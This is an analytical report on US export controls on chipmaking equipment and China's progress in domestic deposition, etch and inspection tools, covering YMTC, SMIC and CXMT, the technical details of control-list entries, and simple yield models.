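YMTC has two working fabs, is installing equipment in a third, also in Wuhan, and plans two more. Each of the three new fabs would eventually make 100,000 wafers a month, raising the company's capacity from 200,000 to 500,000. Some of this capacity will go to DRAM, which YMTC is only beginning to make. Tom's Hardware puts the DRAM share of the third fab at half, whereas Reuters' sources said it would depend on how development went. YMTC will depend more on lithography as it makes more DRAM.

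More than half of the equipment in YMTC's third fab comes from Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' sources, including critical tools for stacking layers vertically. These could include deposition and bonding tools as well as etch tools. YMTC wants a Chinese share of up to 70% for its fourth fab, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), a Brazilian account of Reuters' reporting, gives the minimum as 60%. YMTC intends to make its most advanced chips, with more than 300 layers, at the fourth fab, but construction will not start until 2027 and the company has not yet placed formal orders.

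These shares are well above the 35% for machines installed across all Chinese fabs in 2025, but they may be based on the number of machines rather than their value. The national figures suggested that Chinese machines cost about 55% as much as foreign ones. If that ratio holds here, a 50% share by number is about 35% by value, and a 70% share is about 56%.

Because of Beijing's 50% rule for new capacity, the third fab would probably contain many Chinese tools even if Lam could still sell to it. But the government grants exceptions for advanced lines where no Chinese tool exists, so YMTC's ability to pass the threshold is still some evidence that usable Chinese tools are available.

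YMTC already buys many of its cleaning and polishing machines in China. It still depends on foreign companies for lithography and inspection, according to Jornal 24 Horas. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) describes a continuing foreign dependence in advanced NAND.

YMTC's sales have grown quickly. It had 16.5% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by 권. It ranked fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products that data centres buy. In China it had 38.5% of the market, ahead of Samsung. Its rivals are also advancing, however, and SK hynix already mass-produces a 321-layer chip.

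### Stopped, delayed or made more expensive?

The controls did not stop YMTC. Teardowns confirm that it went on to make a more advanced chip, and its share of world sales rose from 4.8% in 2021 to 11.8% in 2025, according to figures from Evertiq and Reuters.

US export controls probably delayed YMTC. CSIS judged in late 2024 that they had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND, but warned that the setback might not last. YMTC's 294-layer chip appeared soon afterwards, so the technological setback was fairly short. The delay in adding capacity seems to have lasted longer, perhaps more than a year, but memory prices also slumped, so it is impossible to say how much of that delay the controls caused.

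It is harder to tell how much they raised costs. Lower yields and extra processing steps make each working chip more expensive, but YMTC has not published its yields. Its accounts suggest it can afford the extra cost. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on revenue of 47.0 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026). That 71% margin came while demand from AI data centres was pushing up memory prices. If prices fell by 55%, as they did after 2021, and costs stayed the same, YMTC's margin would still be about 35%.

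SMIC seems to have much more trouble working around the controls on EUV than YMTC has working around those on etch tools. Both companies replace one difficult step with several easier ones, but SMIC's method needs foreign scanners and reportedly has very low yields. YMTC can divide a deep hole into shorter ones and buy at least some of the etchers for them from a Chinese company. This makes etch a weaker chokepoint for NAND than EUV is for logic, even though Lam and Tokyo Electron probably still make better etchers.

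YMTC has never had to work with Chinese etchers alone, which is an important limit on the evidence. It had three years to prepare, and it still has the American machines it bought before the controls. Its first two fabs therefore show what happens when a government stops new sales, but they show much less about what would happen if the old machines failed. The third fab will be a better test because YMTC has had to equip it since the controls began. Even there, a high yield in 2027 would prove less if YMTC had used stockpiled foreign etchers for the hardest steps.

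## Deposition tools for advanced logic chips

Filling or coating spaces only a few nanometres wide is among the hardest tasks in making advanced logic chips, whereas the hardest in making NAND is cutting very deep holes. Much other deposition is easier, such as depositing the thick insulation around a chip's upper wires, which changes little from one generation to the next. US regulators therefore use detailed technical descriptions in the control list to try to single out the difficult steps.

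### What the control list covers

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed deposition tools under the code 3B090 and defined them mostly by the films they could produce. In 2023 it moved nearly all of the entries to an older code, 3B001, and added new ones. The table shows the main limits. The 2024 changes come from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

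| Step | October 2022 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filling contacts from reacting gases | Cobalt or tungsten, with no void wider than 3 nm | 2023: any cobalt fill, but tungsten only if it grows selectively from the bottom up |
| Filling contacts or wires by ALD | Tungsten or cobalt, in openings under 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep | 2023: tungsten only, with no minimum depth |
| Metal films in transistor gates | ALD using aluminium and titanium compounds | 2023: ALD of titanium-aluminium carbide |
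| Epitaxy | Not listed | 2023: silicon and silicon-germanium grown at 685 °C or below |
| Insulation between wires | Not listed | 2023: gaps under 25 nm; 2024: wiring with a pitch under 24 nm |
| Insulation in DRAM capacitors | Not listed | 2024: holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide |

One company objected to the 2022 wording, noting that fabs had used gas-deposited tungsten for chips at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. In response, BIS narrowed the tungsten entry and replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words in many other entries. A machine designed for older chips no longer needs a country-wide licence just because a skilled engineer could deposit an advanced film with it. This spares ordinary chipmaking, but a fab might buy the simpler machine and improve it, as it could with ASML's 1980Di scanner.

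The 2023 export-control entry for epitaxy covered only machines that kept the wafer in a high vacuum or inert gas between steps, so a toolmaker could have avoided the control by changing how its machine moved wafers. BIS removed that condition in 2024 to cover machines with similar performance, whatever their layout.

### Filling narrow contacts and wires

A contact is a metal plug that connects a transistor to the wiring above it. To make one from tungsten, a fab etches a hole and coats it with a thin lining, usually titanium nitride, which helps the tungsten stick and protects the material below from the fluorine in the gas used to deposit the tungsten. Tungsten then grows inwards from the walls until it fills the hole.

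Lining a contact hole and filling it with tungsten works less well as the hole gets narrower, because the lining cannot shrink in proportion. If the lining is 3 nm thick, a round contact 40 nm wide has a tungsten core 34 nm wide, which fills 72% of its cross-section. In a contact 15 nm wide, the core is 9 nm wide and fills 36%. The lining conducts poorly, so narrowing the contact raises its resistance much more than the reduction in size alone would. The tungsten growing from opposite walls may also leave a seam or void in the middle.

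Sputtering, the usual form of physical vapour deposition, cannot reliably fill a contact hole on its own. Its atoms travel in nearly straight lines and pile up around the rim, which can close the hole before it is full. More advanced machines grow tungsten upwards from the metal at the bottom and prevent it from growing on the walls, so the contact needs no lining and has no seam. This works only if the metal at the bottom is very clean, because even a thin oxide can stop the growth or add resistance. Several of the controlled machines therefore clean the wafer and deposit two or three films without exposing it to air.

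Copper wires also need a barrier to keep copper atoms from spreading into the surrounding insulation, and this barrier takes up a growing share of the trench as trenches narrow. The export-control list covers machines that deposit a thin layer of cobalt or ruthenium and then copper on top.

It is hard to say at which node these metals become necessary. Intel used cobalt for the lowest wires in its 10 nm chips, while TSMC kept copper in its comparable 7 nm chips. Intel later returned to copper with a thin cobalt coating. A fab without the best metal deposition tools can probably still make a 7 nm chip, but the chip would be slower or use more power. The loss in speed or power efficiency grows at 5 nm and below, the nodes for which Applied Materials began selling selective tungsten deposition machines in 2020.

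Applied Materials and Lam lead in metal deposition, so the United States can restrict this step largely by itself, although Tokyo Electron sells some competing machines.

### Atomic layer deposition of gate films

The gate turns a transistor on and off. It consists of a very thin insulator, usually hafnium oxide, covered by several metal films. One of these films, the work-function metal, helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches. If its thickness varies across the chip, some transistors will switch at too low a voltage and others at too high a voltage.

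ALD controls thickness by building each film in cycles:

1. The machine lets in a gas that reacts with the wafer's surface. The reaction stops once the gas has covered every available site.
2. The machine pumps or flushes out the leftover gas.
3. A second gas reacts with the new layer to form the desired material, and again the reaction stops by itself.
4. The machine flushes out the second gas, and the cycle starts again.

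Each cycle of atomic layer deposition adds about 0.1 nm, so a 2 nm film takes about 20 cycles. If the machine misses one, the film is about 5% too thin. In the gate insulator, this would raise the capacitance by about 5% and let noticeably more current leak through, because electrons tunnel much more easily through a thinner film.

In ordinary chemical vapour deposition, a film keeps growing as long as gas arrives, so it is thicker wherever more gas reaches the surface. A good machine can keep this variation below 5% on a flat wafer, but this is much harder inside a gate-all-around transistor, where the films must also coat the undersides of thin silicon sheets. If the sheets are 10 nm apart and each facing surface has 2 nm of insulator, 6 nm is left for metal. The metal films growing from the two surfaces will meet when each is 3 nm thick, after 30 cycles at 0.1 nm per cycle. If they grow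 faster near the opening, they will seal it and leave a gap inside.

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is slow: if each cycle takes six seconds, a 2 nm film takes two minutes, and one chamber can process at most 30 wafers an hour. Kokusai and Tokyo Electron sell furnaces that coat many wafers at once. Other machines rotate the wafers through separate zones of gas, which saves time on flushing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added certain rotating machines to its export-control list in 2023 because their plasma designs also keep unwanted particles out of the film.

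Intel introduced hafnium-based gate insulators at 45 nm in 2007. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) became more important for the metal films when chipmakers moved from flat transistors to fins, which Intel did at 22 nm and most others at 16 or 14 nm. Sputtering can coat the top of a flat gate, but it coats the sides of a tall fin too thinly. SMIC has therefore needed ALD for these metal films since its 14 nm process.

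The US list covers tools for depositing the work-function metal but has no entry for tools that deposit the hafnium oxide beneath it, probably because many older chips use that film too. Under the end-use control, a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips would still need a licence to buy an American hafnium oxide tool.

ASM International of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron and Kokusai of Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam of the United States all sell atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools. The American controls therefore left Chinese fabs with other good suppliers until the Netherlands and Japan imposed their own controls in 2023.

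### Epitaxy for gate-all-around transistors

Fabs make gate-all-around transistors from a stack of silicon and silicon-germanium layers, each usually 5 to 15 nm thick. Each layer has to continue the crystal pattern of the one below, or the finished silicon sheets will contain defects that impede the current.

Ordinary deposition tools cannot make this stack because they produce films whose atoms are disordered or arranged in many small crystals. Even an epitaxy tool has little room for error. Atoms are about 4.2% farther apart in pure germanium than in silicon. In a silicon-germanium mixture with 30% germanium, the difference is about 1.3%, or roughly one extra row of atoms in every 80. A thin layer can stretch or compress to fit, but if it is too thick or too hot, the crystal slips and forms defects. Heat also makes germanium drift into the silicon, which blurs the boundary that the later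 etch depends on.

The controlled machines work at 685 °C or below. Lower temperatures make it harder to remove silicon's natural oxide, and any oxide left on the wafer would interrupt the crystal as it grows. Older machines could bake the oxide off at a much higher temperature, but that heat would damage an advanced transistor. The 2023 export-control entry therefore describes a machine with a separate chamber for cleaning the wafer before growth.

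Chipmakers used epitaxy in logic chips well before gate-all-around transistors. Intel first used silicon-germanium beside the gate at 90 nm, where it squeezes the silicon and speeds up the current, and fin transistors use it there too. Gate-all-around transistors also need epitaxy to grow the whole stack from which the transistor is made. Samsung started producing gate-all-around chips at its 3 nm node in 2022, and TSMC (2 nm) and Intel (18A) followed in 2025.

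The American company Applied Materials and the Dutch company ASM International are the main suppliers of epitaxy tools for advanced logic. Fully denying a country these tools therefore depends on the US and Dutch governments, and on the Japanese government for any substitute a Japanese company could offer.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

NAURA and Piotech are the best-known Chinese makers of deposition tools. NAURA is strongest in physical vapour deposition and also makes furnaces, chemical vapour deposition and epitaxy tools. Piotech's main strengths are atomic layer deposition and plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which uses plasma to grow films at lower temperatures (Liu, 2026, *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs*). Piotech's largest shareholder is the Chinese government's chip investment fund, with a 16.5% stake.

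The two companies' progress is clearest in mature tools, and Chinese firms' share of world sales is much larger in physical vapour deposition than in ALD. Every chip, old or new, needs plasma-deposited insulation and sputtered metal, so a company can sell many machines that deposit them without serving the hardest steps in making an advanced transistor. NAURA's growth is therefore a poor guide to its technical level. Li (2026), in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*, reports that research spending and thinner margins held back the company's profit.

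In June 2026 Piotech announced a plan to buy a controlling stake in Wuxi Shangji, which makes physical and chemical vapour deposition tools and etchers. The purchase could help Piotech combine several steps in one machine, as the controlled metal tools do. But Wuxi Shangji was founded only in 2021, and its customers include makers of power devices and chip packages. Piotech would also have to make the different kinds of chamber work together to produce a clean 9 nm contact, which is much harder than owning them.

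Leadmicro, a smaller Chinese company that began with ALD tools for solar cells, is better evidence of progress in advanced films. 中财网's *微导纳米ALD技术突破 半导体设备进入放量拐点* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, reports that several Chinese logic and memory makers have installed its ALD machines on the production lines where they build transistors and memory cells. Leadmicro's chip-tool revenue rose 169% in 2025 to 881 million yuan (about $120 million), and it had another 1.5 billion yuan of orders. A Leadmicro plasma tool for hard masks has reached volume production.

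Brokers often benefit from optimistic forecasts, and repeat orders aren't evidence of which films the customers make. A logic company could be using Leadmicro's atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools at the 28 nm node, where Leadmicro first sold a machine for gate insulators. Still, fabs rarely place batch orders for tools that don't work, so Chinese ALD has moved beyond prototypes.

In September 2025, AMEC, better known for its etchers, announced ALD tools for metal gates and a silicon-germanium epitaxy tool, which target two of the controlled steps. The announcement does not establish that these tools can match those of ASM International or Applied Materials in production, and Chinese epitaxy for gate-all-around transistors remains unproven.

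Demand is helping all of these companies. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports strong orders for deposition and electroplating tools, though late component deliveries could delay sales.

### Do the controls matter at 7 nm and 5 nm?

Some of the listed tools would be of little use to SMIC today. The 2024 entry for insulation applies to wires with a pitch below 24 nm, but the finest wires in a 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 40 nm. Machines for growing stacks of silicon and silicon-germanium will matter only when a Chinese fab tries to make gate-all-around transistors.

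Most of the listed tools are already relevant to chips made today. When BIS expanded the list in 2023, it judged that nearly all the new items were used only for logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm and below. SMIC's 7 nm chips have fin-shaped transistors, so they need gate metals deposited by ALD, low-resistance contacts and epitaxial layers beside the gate. The epitaxy entry's temperature limit also applies to machines that grow these layers, if they have the other listed features.

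The controls did not prevent SMIC from making 7 nm chips, because it had bought the necessary machines before October 2022. They are more likely to limit how many it can make. Each additional production line needs its own ALD, metal and epitaxy tools, and SMIC can install the best ones only if it has stockpiled them, obtains a licence or finds a way around the rules. Chinese substitutes can ease the shortage one film at a time, but a missing tool at any step still limits the whole line.

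It is hard to tell how severe this limit is. China's advanced logic capacity has grown slowly, which could mean that SMIC lacks deposition tools, but low yields or a shortage of etch or metrology tools would also slow growth. If SMIC were expanding quickly with Chinese ALD and epitaxy tools, that would be strong evidence that these controls had stopped working.

The controls would probably have more effect on a move to gate-all-around transistors. SMIC chose its older tools for fins, and some may not suit the new stacks or be able to coat the narrow spaces between sheets. SMIC could adapt the epitaxy machines it already owns, so the lack of new ones might not stop early research. It would be a bigger obstacle to high-volume production, because every wafer needs the full stack with almost no defects.

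The EUV ban may delay this test of the epitaxy control. Gate-all-around transistors do not strictly require EUV, but Samsung, TSMC and Intel all use it to make them. Without it, SMIC would have to pattern the new transistors with DUV scanners while also learning to build them. As long as the EUV ban keeps SMIC making FinFETs, the epitaxy control is partly a backup to the ban. It would become much more important if China developed a usable EUV scanner.

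### High-bandwidth memory at CXMT

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could make deposition a bottleneck sooner. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, needs both good DRAM dies and through-silicon vias to make HBM. The United States has restricted sales of HBM itself to China since December 2024, which gives Chinese makers of AI processors strong reason to want a domestic supplier.

To make a through-silicon via, a fab etches a deep hole, lines it with insulation, adds a barrier and a thin layer of copper, and then fills the hole with electroplated copper. Later it grinds and etches the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias. The country-wide US entries for this process cover the etchers that cut the holes and expose the vias, but not the deposition tools that fill them.

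The deposition tools used to line and fill through-silicon vias are easier to replace than the ones for transistors. A typical via is about 5 micrometres wide, more than 300 times the width of a 15 nm contact, so a lining that is a few nanometres too thick makes little difference. The fab still has to avoid voids in thousands of vias per die, but it can use machines similar to those that Chinese toolmakers already sell for other kinds of advanced packaging.

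NAURA is also trying to enter packaging, a later stage of the process. Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) describes NAURA's purchase of a start-up that makes tools for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper on two dies directly. The start-up has not yet reached mass production. HBM makers can still join dies with small solder bumps, so CXMT does not need hybrid bonding to begin making HBM.

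DRAM cells are harder to shrink because each cell's capacitor sits in a deep, narrow hole, and a smaller cell has less room for it. If a cell's area shrinks from 0.0026 to 0.0019 square micrometres and the hole shrinks in proportion, the hole becomes about 15% narrower. With the same depth and film thickness, the capacitor then has about 15% less wall area and holds less charge. To compensate, the fab needs a deeper hole, a thinner insulator, or an insulator with a dielectric constant (its ability to store charge) about 17% higher.

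Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is well suited to coating deep, narrow holes evenly. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two export-control entries for ALD machines. One covers tools that can deposit an insulator with a dielectric constant above 35 in holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide. Fabs use these tools to make today's advanced DRAM. BIS did not put them under a country-wide control, so American sellers need a licence mainly when the buyer is an advanced fab or a company on a US restricted-party list.

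CXMT's HBM lines probably meet the second condition, because a DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias counts as advanced even if its cells are large. American companies that knowingly supply such lines therefore need a licence, whether the tool is for capacitors or for simple copper plating. The end-use control can legally cover all of CXMT's HBM deposition today, but in practice it probably affects capacitor films most, because Chinese ALD is less mature and Chinese substitutes for via tools are easier to make.

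CXMT has not said which machines deposit its capacitor films, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on foreign tools. It may also be able to buy some from Japanese companies, because Japan's government mainly restricts particular types of tool. Even so, CXMT has a more immediate use for advanced ALD than SMIC has for gate-all-around epitaxy, and it can make HBM without EUV scanners.

The other 2024 entry for capacitor films is a country-wide control on tools for holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, which BIS associates with future 3D DRAM. In very deep holes, the time gas needs to reach the bottom rises roughly with the square of the aspect ratio, so going from 50:1 to 200:1 would make each pulse about 16 times as long. Like 3D NAND, 3D DRAM would let a company add memory by building upwards instead of shrinking features. If CXMT took that route to avoid EUV, deposition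 and etch tools would become even more important to it.

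## Inspection and metrology tools

When an ALD tool misses a cycle and leaves a gate film 5% too thin, the fab finds out either from a metrology tool or weeks later, when the chips fail. The same is true of a bad etch or a misplaced exposure.

Analysts often rank inspection and metrology tools next to lithography as a chokepoint. Most of these tools have more than one supplier, so their strength as a chokepoint comes more from KLA's lead over its rivals and the difficulty of raising yield without them. *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, a Semiliterate newsletter article from around 2021, went too far in describing "a lot of metrology/inspection tools", along with EUV and immersion scanners, as having only one supplier.

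### What each kind of tool does

Optical inspection tools look for defects by comparing chips that should be identical. The machine scans the wafer with light, subtracts one chip's image from its neighbour's and records where they differ. Bright-field tools collect the light that reflects straight back, which works well for detecting flaws in the pattern. Dark-field tools collect only scattered light, so stray particles stand out and the scan can go faster. Many defects that ruin a chip are much smaller than the wavelength of the light, so they appear only as faint changes in brightness, which software has to distinguish from harmless roughness.

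Optical tools made up 74% of the inspection and metrology market in 2022, electron-beam tools 20% and X-ray tools 2%, according to the Chinese brokerage 国海证券 (2024). Optical tools dominate because they combine precision with speed. A fab without them could examine small areas of a wafer by other means, but it would miss most random defects.

Electron-beam tools can resolve details of a few nanometres. They can also find some faults below the surface, because a contact with no connection underneath collects charge and looks darker or brighter than its neighbours. But they are slow. A beam that reads 100 million spots a second, each 10 nm across, would need 82 days to cover a 300 mm wafer. Fabs therefore use electron beams mainly on small areas that engineers consider risky, or on places where an optical tool has found something. They often identify defects that the optical tool could only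 locate.

Mask inspection matters because a flaw in a mask is repeated in every exposure. If the mask holds one large AI chip, a single fatal flaw reduces the yield to zero. A fab can print a test wafer and inspect that instead, but this takes longer and may not show whether a flaw comes from the mask or the wafer.

Overlay tools check how well a new pattern lines up with the layer below. Lithos Graphien explains that they do this after exposure, while the fab can still strip the resist and print the pattern again. Once the etcher has cut the pattern into the film, any error is permanent. A fab without overlay tools would have to rely on the scanner's alignment, which is especially risky in multi-patterning because it requires extra exposures.

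The remaining tools measure dimensions and films. A specialised electron microscope measures the width of individual lines. Optical tools calculate the shape of a repeating pattern, or the thickness of a film, from the light it reflects. X-rays can measure some holes that are too deep for ordinary light. Without these tools, an etcher or deposition tool could drift out of its limits and go unnoticed for weeks.

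| Kind of tool | Main suppliers | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Optical wafer inspection | KLA, Applied Materials (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | KLA far ahead |
| Electron-beam inspection | Applied Materials, KLA (US), ASML (Netherlands), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Several strong suppliers |
| Inspection of DUV masks | KLA (US), Lasertec (Japan) | KLA ahead |
| Inspection of EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | One supplier |
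| Overlay | KLA (US), ASML (Netherlands) | Two main suppliers |
| Line width by electron microscope | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | Hitachi High-Tech ahead |
| Optical measurement of shapes and films | KLA, Onto (US), Nova (Israel) | Several suppliers |

Only one row in the table, EUV mask inspection, has a single supplier. Japan Corporate History & Strategy's *Semiconductor Equipment* describes Lasertec as the only company that makes inspection systems for EUV masks. KLA's optical tools can also check these masks, but they use longer wavelengths, which miss some flaws that EUV light would print. Lasertec's monopoly matters little to SMIC as long as SMIC has no EUV scanners.

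### KLA's lead and the governments involved

KLA sells tools in nearly every category, and estimates of its overall share vary widely. Global Market Insights, a market-research firm, puts it at just over 49% in 2025, compared with Castellano's 73.8%. The firm estimates that KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec, Onto and ASML together had 78.8%.

Market shares in electron-beam tools are even less certain. Applied Materials said it held more than 50% of that market in 2022, while Sealand Securities (国海证券) puts ASML's share at about 50%. The two figures are probably based on different definitions, since some counts include the microscopes that measure line width and others don't. Castellano thinks Applied Materials framed its claim selectively, because KLA was gaining share in the much larger optical market at the time.

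For export controls, the suppliers' locations matter more than KLA's exact share. A US ban would stop sales by KLA, Applied Materials and Onto, but Hitachi High-Tech's electron microscopes and ASML's overlay tools would remain available unless Japan and the Netherlands also restricted them. The only inspection and metrology tools on Japan's 2023 control list were those for inspecting EUV masks, so the list did not restrict Hitachi's microscopes, which measure line widths. Nova is in Israel, which is outside the three-country agreement, but the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to tools made there.

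KLA also builds tools abroad, and its *Annual report* (2026) lists manufacturing subsidiaries in Singapore, Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom. The US-persons rule still limits KLA's ability to supply advanced Chinese fabs from those factories.

A new rival would have trouble catching up with KLA even if it could copy the hardware. Inspection software is trained on examples to separate fatal defects from harmless ones, and the most useful examples come from the most advanced fabs. Fuller reports that KLA uses data from customers' fabs to make its tools more precise, and that this has put it far ahead of potential competitors. KLA has more than 57,000 tools installed and over 1,600 applications engineers working with customers, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026).

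### A simple model of yield

Engineers often estimate yield with this formula:

share of good chips = exp(−A × D)

The probability that a chip works is exp(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that one is enough to ruin a chip. If the chip is divided into n tiny squares, each has a probability of A × D ÷ n of containing a fatal defect. The chip works only if no square contains one, which has a probability of (1 − A × D ÷ n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−A × D).

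For an AI chip of 6 cm², a defect density of 0.1 per cm² yields about 55% good chips (exp(−0.6)), and a density of 0.3 per cm² yields about 17% (exp(−1.8)). The same change lowers the yield of a 1 cm² phone processor only from 90% to 74%. Poor defect control is therefore a bigger problem for the large AI chips that the export controls are mainly meant to restrict.

If a wafer holds 80 of the AI chips, the fab gets about 44 good ones per wafer at the lower defect density and 13 at the higher one. Making the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants in 2026 would take about 36,000 wafers at the lower density and 121,000 at the higher. The reported yields "as low as 20%" on SMIC's 5 nm process would correspond to about 0.27 fatal defects per cm² if they referred to chips of this size.

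Real yields tend to be higher than the formula predicts because defects cluster. Ten defects on one chip ruin only that chip, not the ten they could ruin if spread across the wafer. A common correction gives the yield as (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2, the AI chip's yield is 59% at the lower defect density and 28% at the higher. Designers can also include spare circuits, or sell a chip with a faulty section switched off. These measures reduce the loss, but a fab with three times the defect density still gets far fewer usable chips from each wafer.

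### Why late discovery slows a fab down

Defect densities from different steps add up. If each of 500 steps adds 0.0002 fatal defects per cm², the total is 0.1. If one etch chamber then begins to shed particles and adds another 0.2, the AI chip's yield drops from 55% to 17%. The other 499 steps work as well as before, so the chipmaker has to find the one step that caused the drop.

According to Castellano, making an advanced chip takes more than 700 steps over three months. If the faulty etch happens one month in, on a line that starts 500 wafers a day, and an inspection tool finds the fault within a day, 500 wafers will have gone through the bad chamber. At about 31 lost chips per wafer, the fab would lose roughly 15,000 chips. If the fab learns of the fault only when it tests finished chips two months later, 30,000 wafers will have gone through, and it would lose more than 900,000 chips.

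Finding defects late also delays improvements to a new process. Suppose each round of experiments lowers the defect density by 10%. The fab needs 11 rounds to get from 0.3 to 0.1 (0.3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.09). If engineers can judge each change from inspection results after two weeks, that takes about five months. If they have to wait three months for finished wafers, it takes almost three years. Fabs run several experiments at once, so the real gap would be smaller, but engineers still have to wait for a result before they can build on it. KLA (2025) similarly told investors on an earnings call that its tools shorten the time needed to debug a process and start up a new fab.

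### Older tools, fewer checks and electrical tests

A fab that cannot buy new inspection tools can get some of the same information from older machines, but a tool designed for 28 nm chips will miss many of the smaller defects that are fatal at 7 nm. Engineers can sometimes make an older machine more sensitive by scanning more slowly. They then need more machines to check the same number of wafers, and the most sensitive setting may still be too coarse.

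Fabs inspect only a sample of their wafers, so a fab short of inspection tools can inspect fewer, but it then finds faults later. If it checks one batch in 20 instead of one in five, about four times as many batches go through a faulty machine before an inspection catches the problem.

Electrical tests are the most useful substitute for inspection and metrology tools because they measure whether circuits work. Fabs put small test circuits in the gaps between chips and can measure them once the first wiring is in place, well before the wafer is finished. A test may reveal that one contact in a million has failed, but it usually can't show whether the hole was too narrow, the cleaning incomplete or the metal badly deposited. To find the cause, engineers must cut the chip open and examine the failure under a microscope, one site at a time.

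This method works better for memory than for logic. A memory chip is a regular grid of cells, so a test shows exactly where each failure is, and manufacturers include spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones. YMTC can therefore probably tolerate worse inspection than SMIC can. But the difference may be shrinking. According to Quartr, KLA now sees as much need for process control in memory as in high-end logic.

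### What Chinese suppliers can do in 2026

In 2023 Fuller found that Chinese companies had made little progress beyond simple tasks, such as inspecting blank wafers before production. They have since moved into harder ones. The best-known specialist is Skyverse, based in Shenzhen, which makes inspection and metrology tools. According to a broker's report, *中科飞测(688361.SH)* (葛 and 刘, 2026), it had nine product lines in January 2026, seven in volume production and two in trials at fabs.

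By spring, Skyverse's dark-field tool for patterned wafers had passed its trials and was selling in batches. Several leading Chinese fabs were still testing its bright-field tool, which competes with some of KLA's most important products. An X-ray tool for measuring deep etched holes had also passed a trial at a memory maker, which suggests that Chinese suppliers are not limited to older types of chip. But passing a trial at one customer does not show how well a tool works across a whole factory.

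Skyverse (中科飞测) is growing quickly from a small base. Its preliminary results, *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026), show revenue of 2.05 billion yuan (about $285 million), up 49% from the year before. It made a small profit, but would have lost 122 million yuan without one-off items. The Henry Fund reports that KLA's process-control business had revenue of $10.95 billion in the year to June 2025, about 38 times Skyverse's.

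Skyverse spent 32% of its revenue on research in 2025, or about $90 million. KLA expects its research spending to fall to 11% of revenue by 2030, so the share must be higher now. With revenue of $13.58 billion in the year to June 2026, KLA probably spent at least $1.5 billion on research, more than 16 times as much as Skyverse.

RSIC, in Shanghai, specialises in tools that measure films and small structures. Jingce, which began with equipment for testing display panels, makes similar tools and electron-beam ones. AMEC, the etch company, is also expanding into this area. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) includes metrology among AMEC's 54 types of tool.

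The best estimate is still Bernstein's, that Chinese companies met about 10% of China's demand for process control in 2025. *2026年度半导体设备行业策略* (周 and 李, 2026) gives a looser figure of under 25%. For etch and thin-film deposition, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports domestic shares above 40%, based on industry association data. Those shares may be of machines rather than spending, which would exaggerate the contrast with process control. But Chinese companies' world sales of etch tools imply a domestic share of about 30%, which is still three times their share in process control.

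The gap could narrow. *China Semicap*, another Bernstein study (Lin and Rasgon, 2026), lists process control among the three areas where Chinese suppliers made the best progress in 2025. If their sales grew by 50% a year in a flat market, their share would pass a third in 2028. Such growth will be harder to sustain once they have taken over the easier tasks because, according to Yole Group, Chinese fabs still depend on foreign companies for high-end inspection and metrology.

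### Why Chinese inspection trails Chinese etch

An advanced inspection tool needs lenses that focus ultraviolet light with almost no distortion, a very bright and very steady light source, and detectors that can read billions of points a second with little noise. China has few suppliers of such parts. In the broker's report *细致检测攻坚克难，精准度量引领进步*, 张益敏 (2022) blamed this on the country's relatively weak base in high-end optics and electronics. The report also said that each type of tool has only a small market, so the field received little attention and Chinese companies long worked on it separately. Etchers depend more on plasma, gas flow and chamber materials. AMEC and NAURA have had longer to improve in these areas, and larger markets to pay for the work.

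AMEC has also sold to TSMC, while Chinese inspection companies have learned mostly from Chinese fabs. Fuller warned that toolmakers without access to leading foreign fabs could lose touch with the latest problems and fall further behind. Data from SMIC's 7 nm line can help Skyverse train its software to recognise defects there, but it doesn't include defects that occur only in more advanced processes.

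Fabs are cautious about buying unproven inspection tools because these tools are harder to check than etchers. A fab can check a new etcher by measuring the wafers it produces. If a new inspection tool reports no defects, the wafer may be clean or the tool may have missed them, and the fab needs a tool it already trusts to find out. This makes it hard for rivals to compete with KLA in a new fab, but Chinese fabs that already have KLA tools can use them to test Chinese-made inspection tools.

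### Tools bought before the controls

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022, and YMTC's 294-layer chip reached the market early in 2025. Both companies had been able to buy foreign inspection tools for years. This is the main reason to doubt that controls on such tools limit what Chinese fabs can make.

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that SMIC and YMTC were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers, including KLA, between 2022 and 2024. KLA earned 33% of its revenue, or about $4 billion, from China in its 2025 financial year. That was about 14 times Skyverse's 2025 revenue, although much of KLA's Chinese revenue came from fabs that make older chips.

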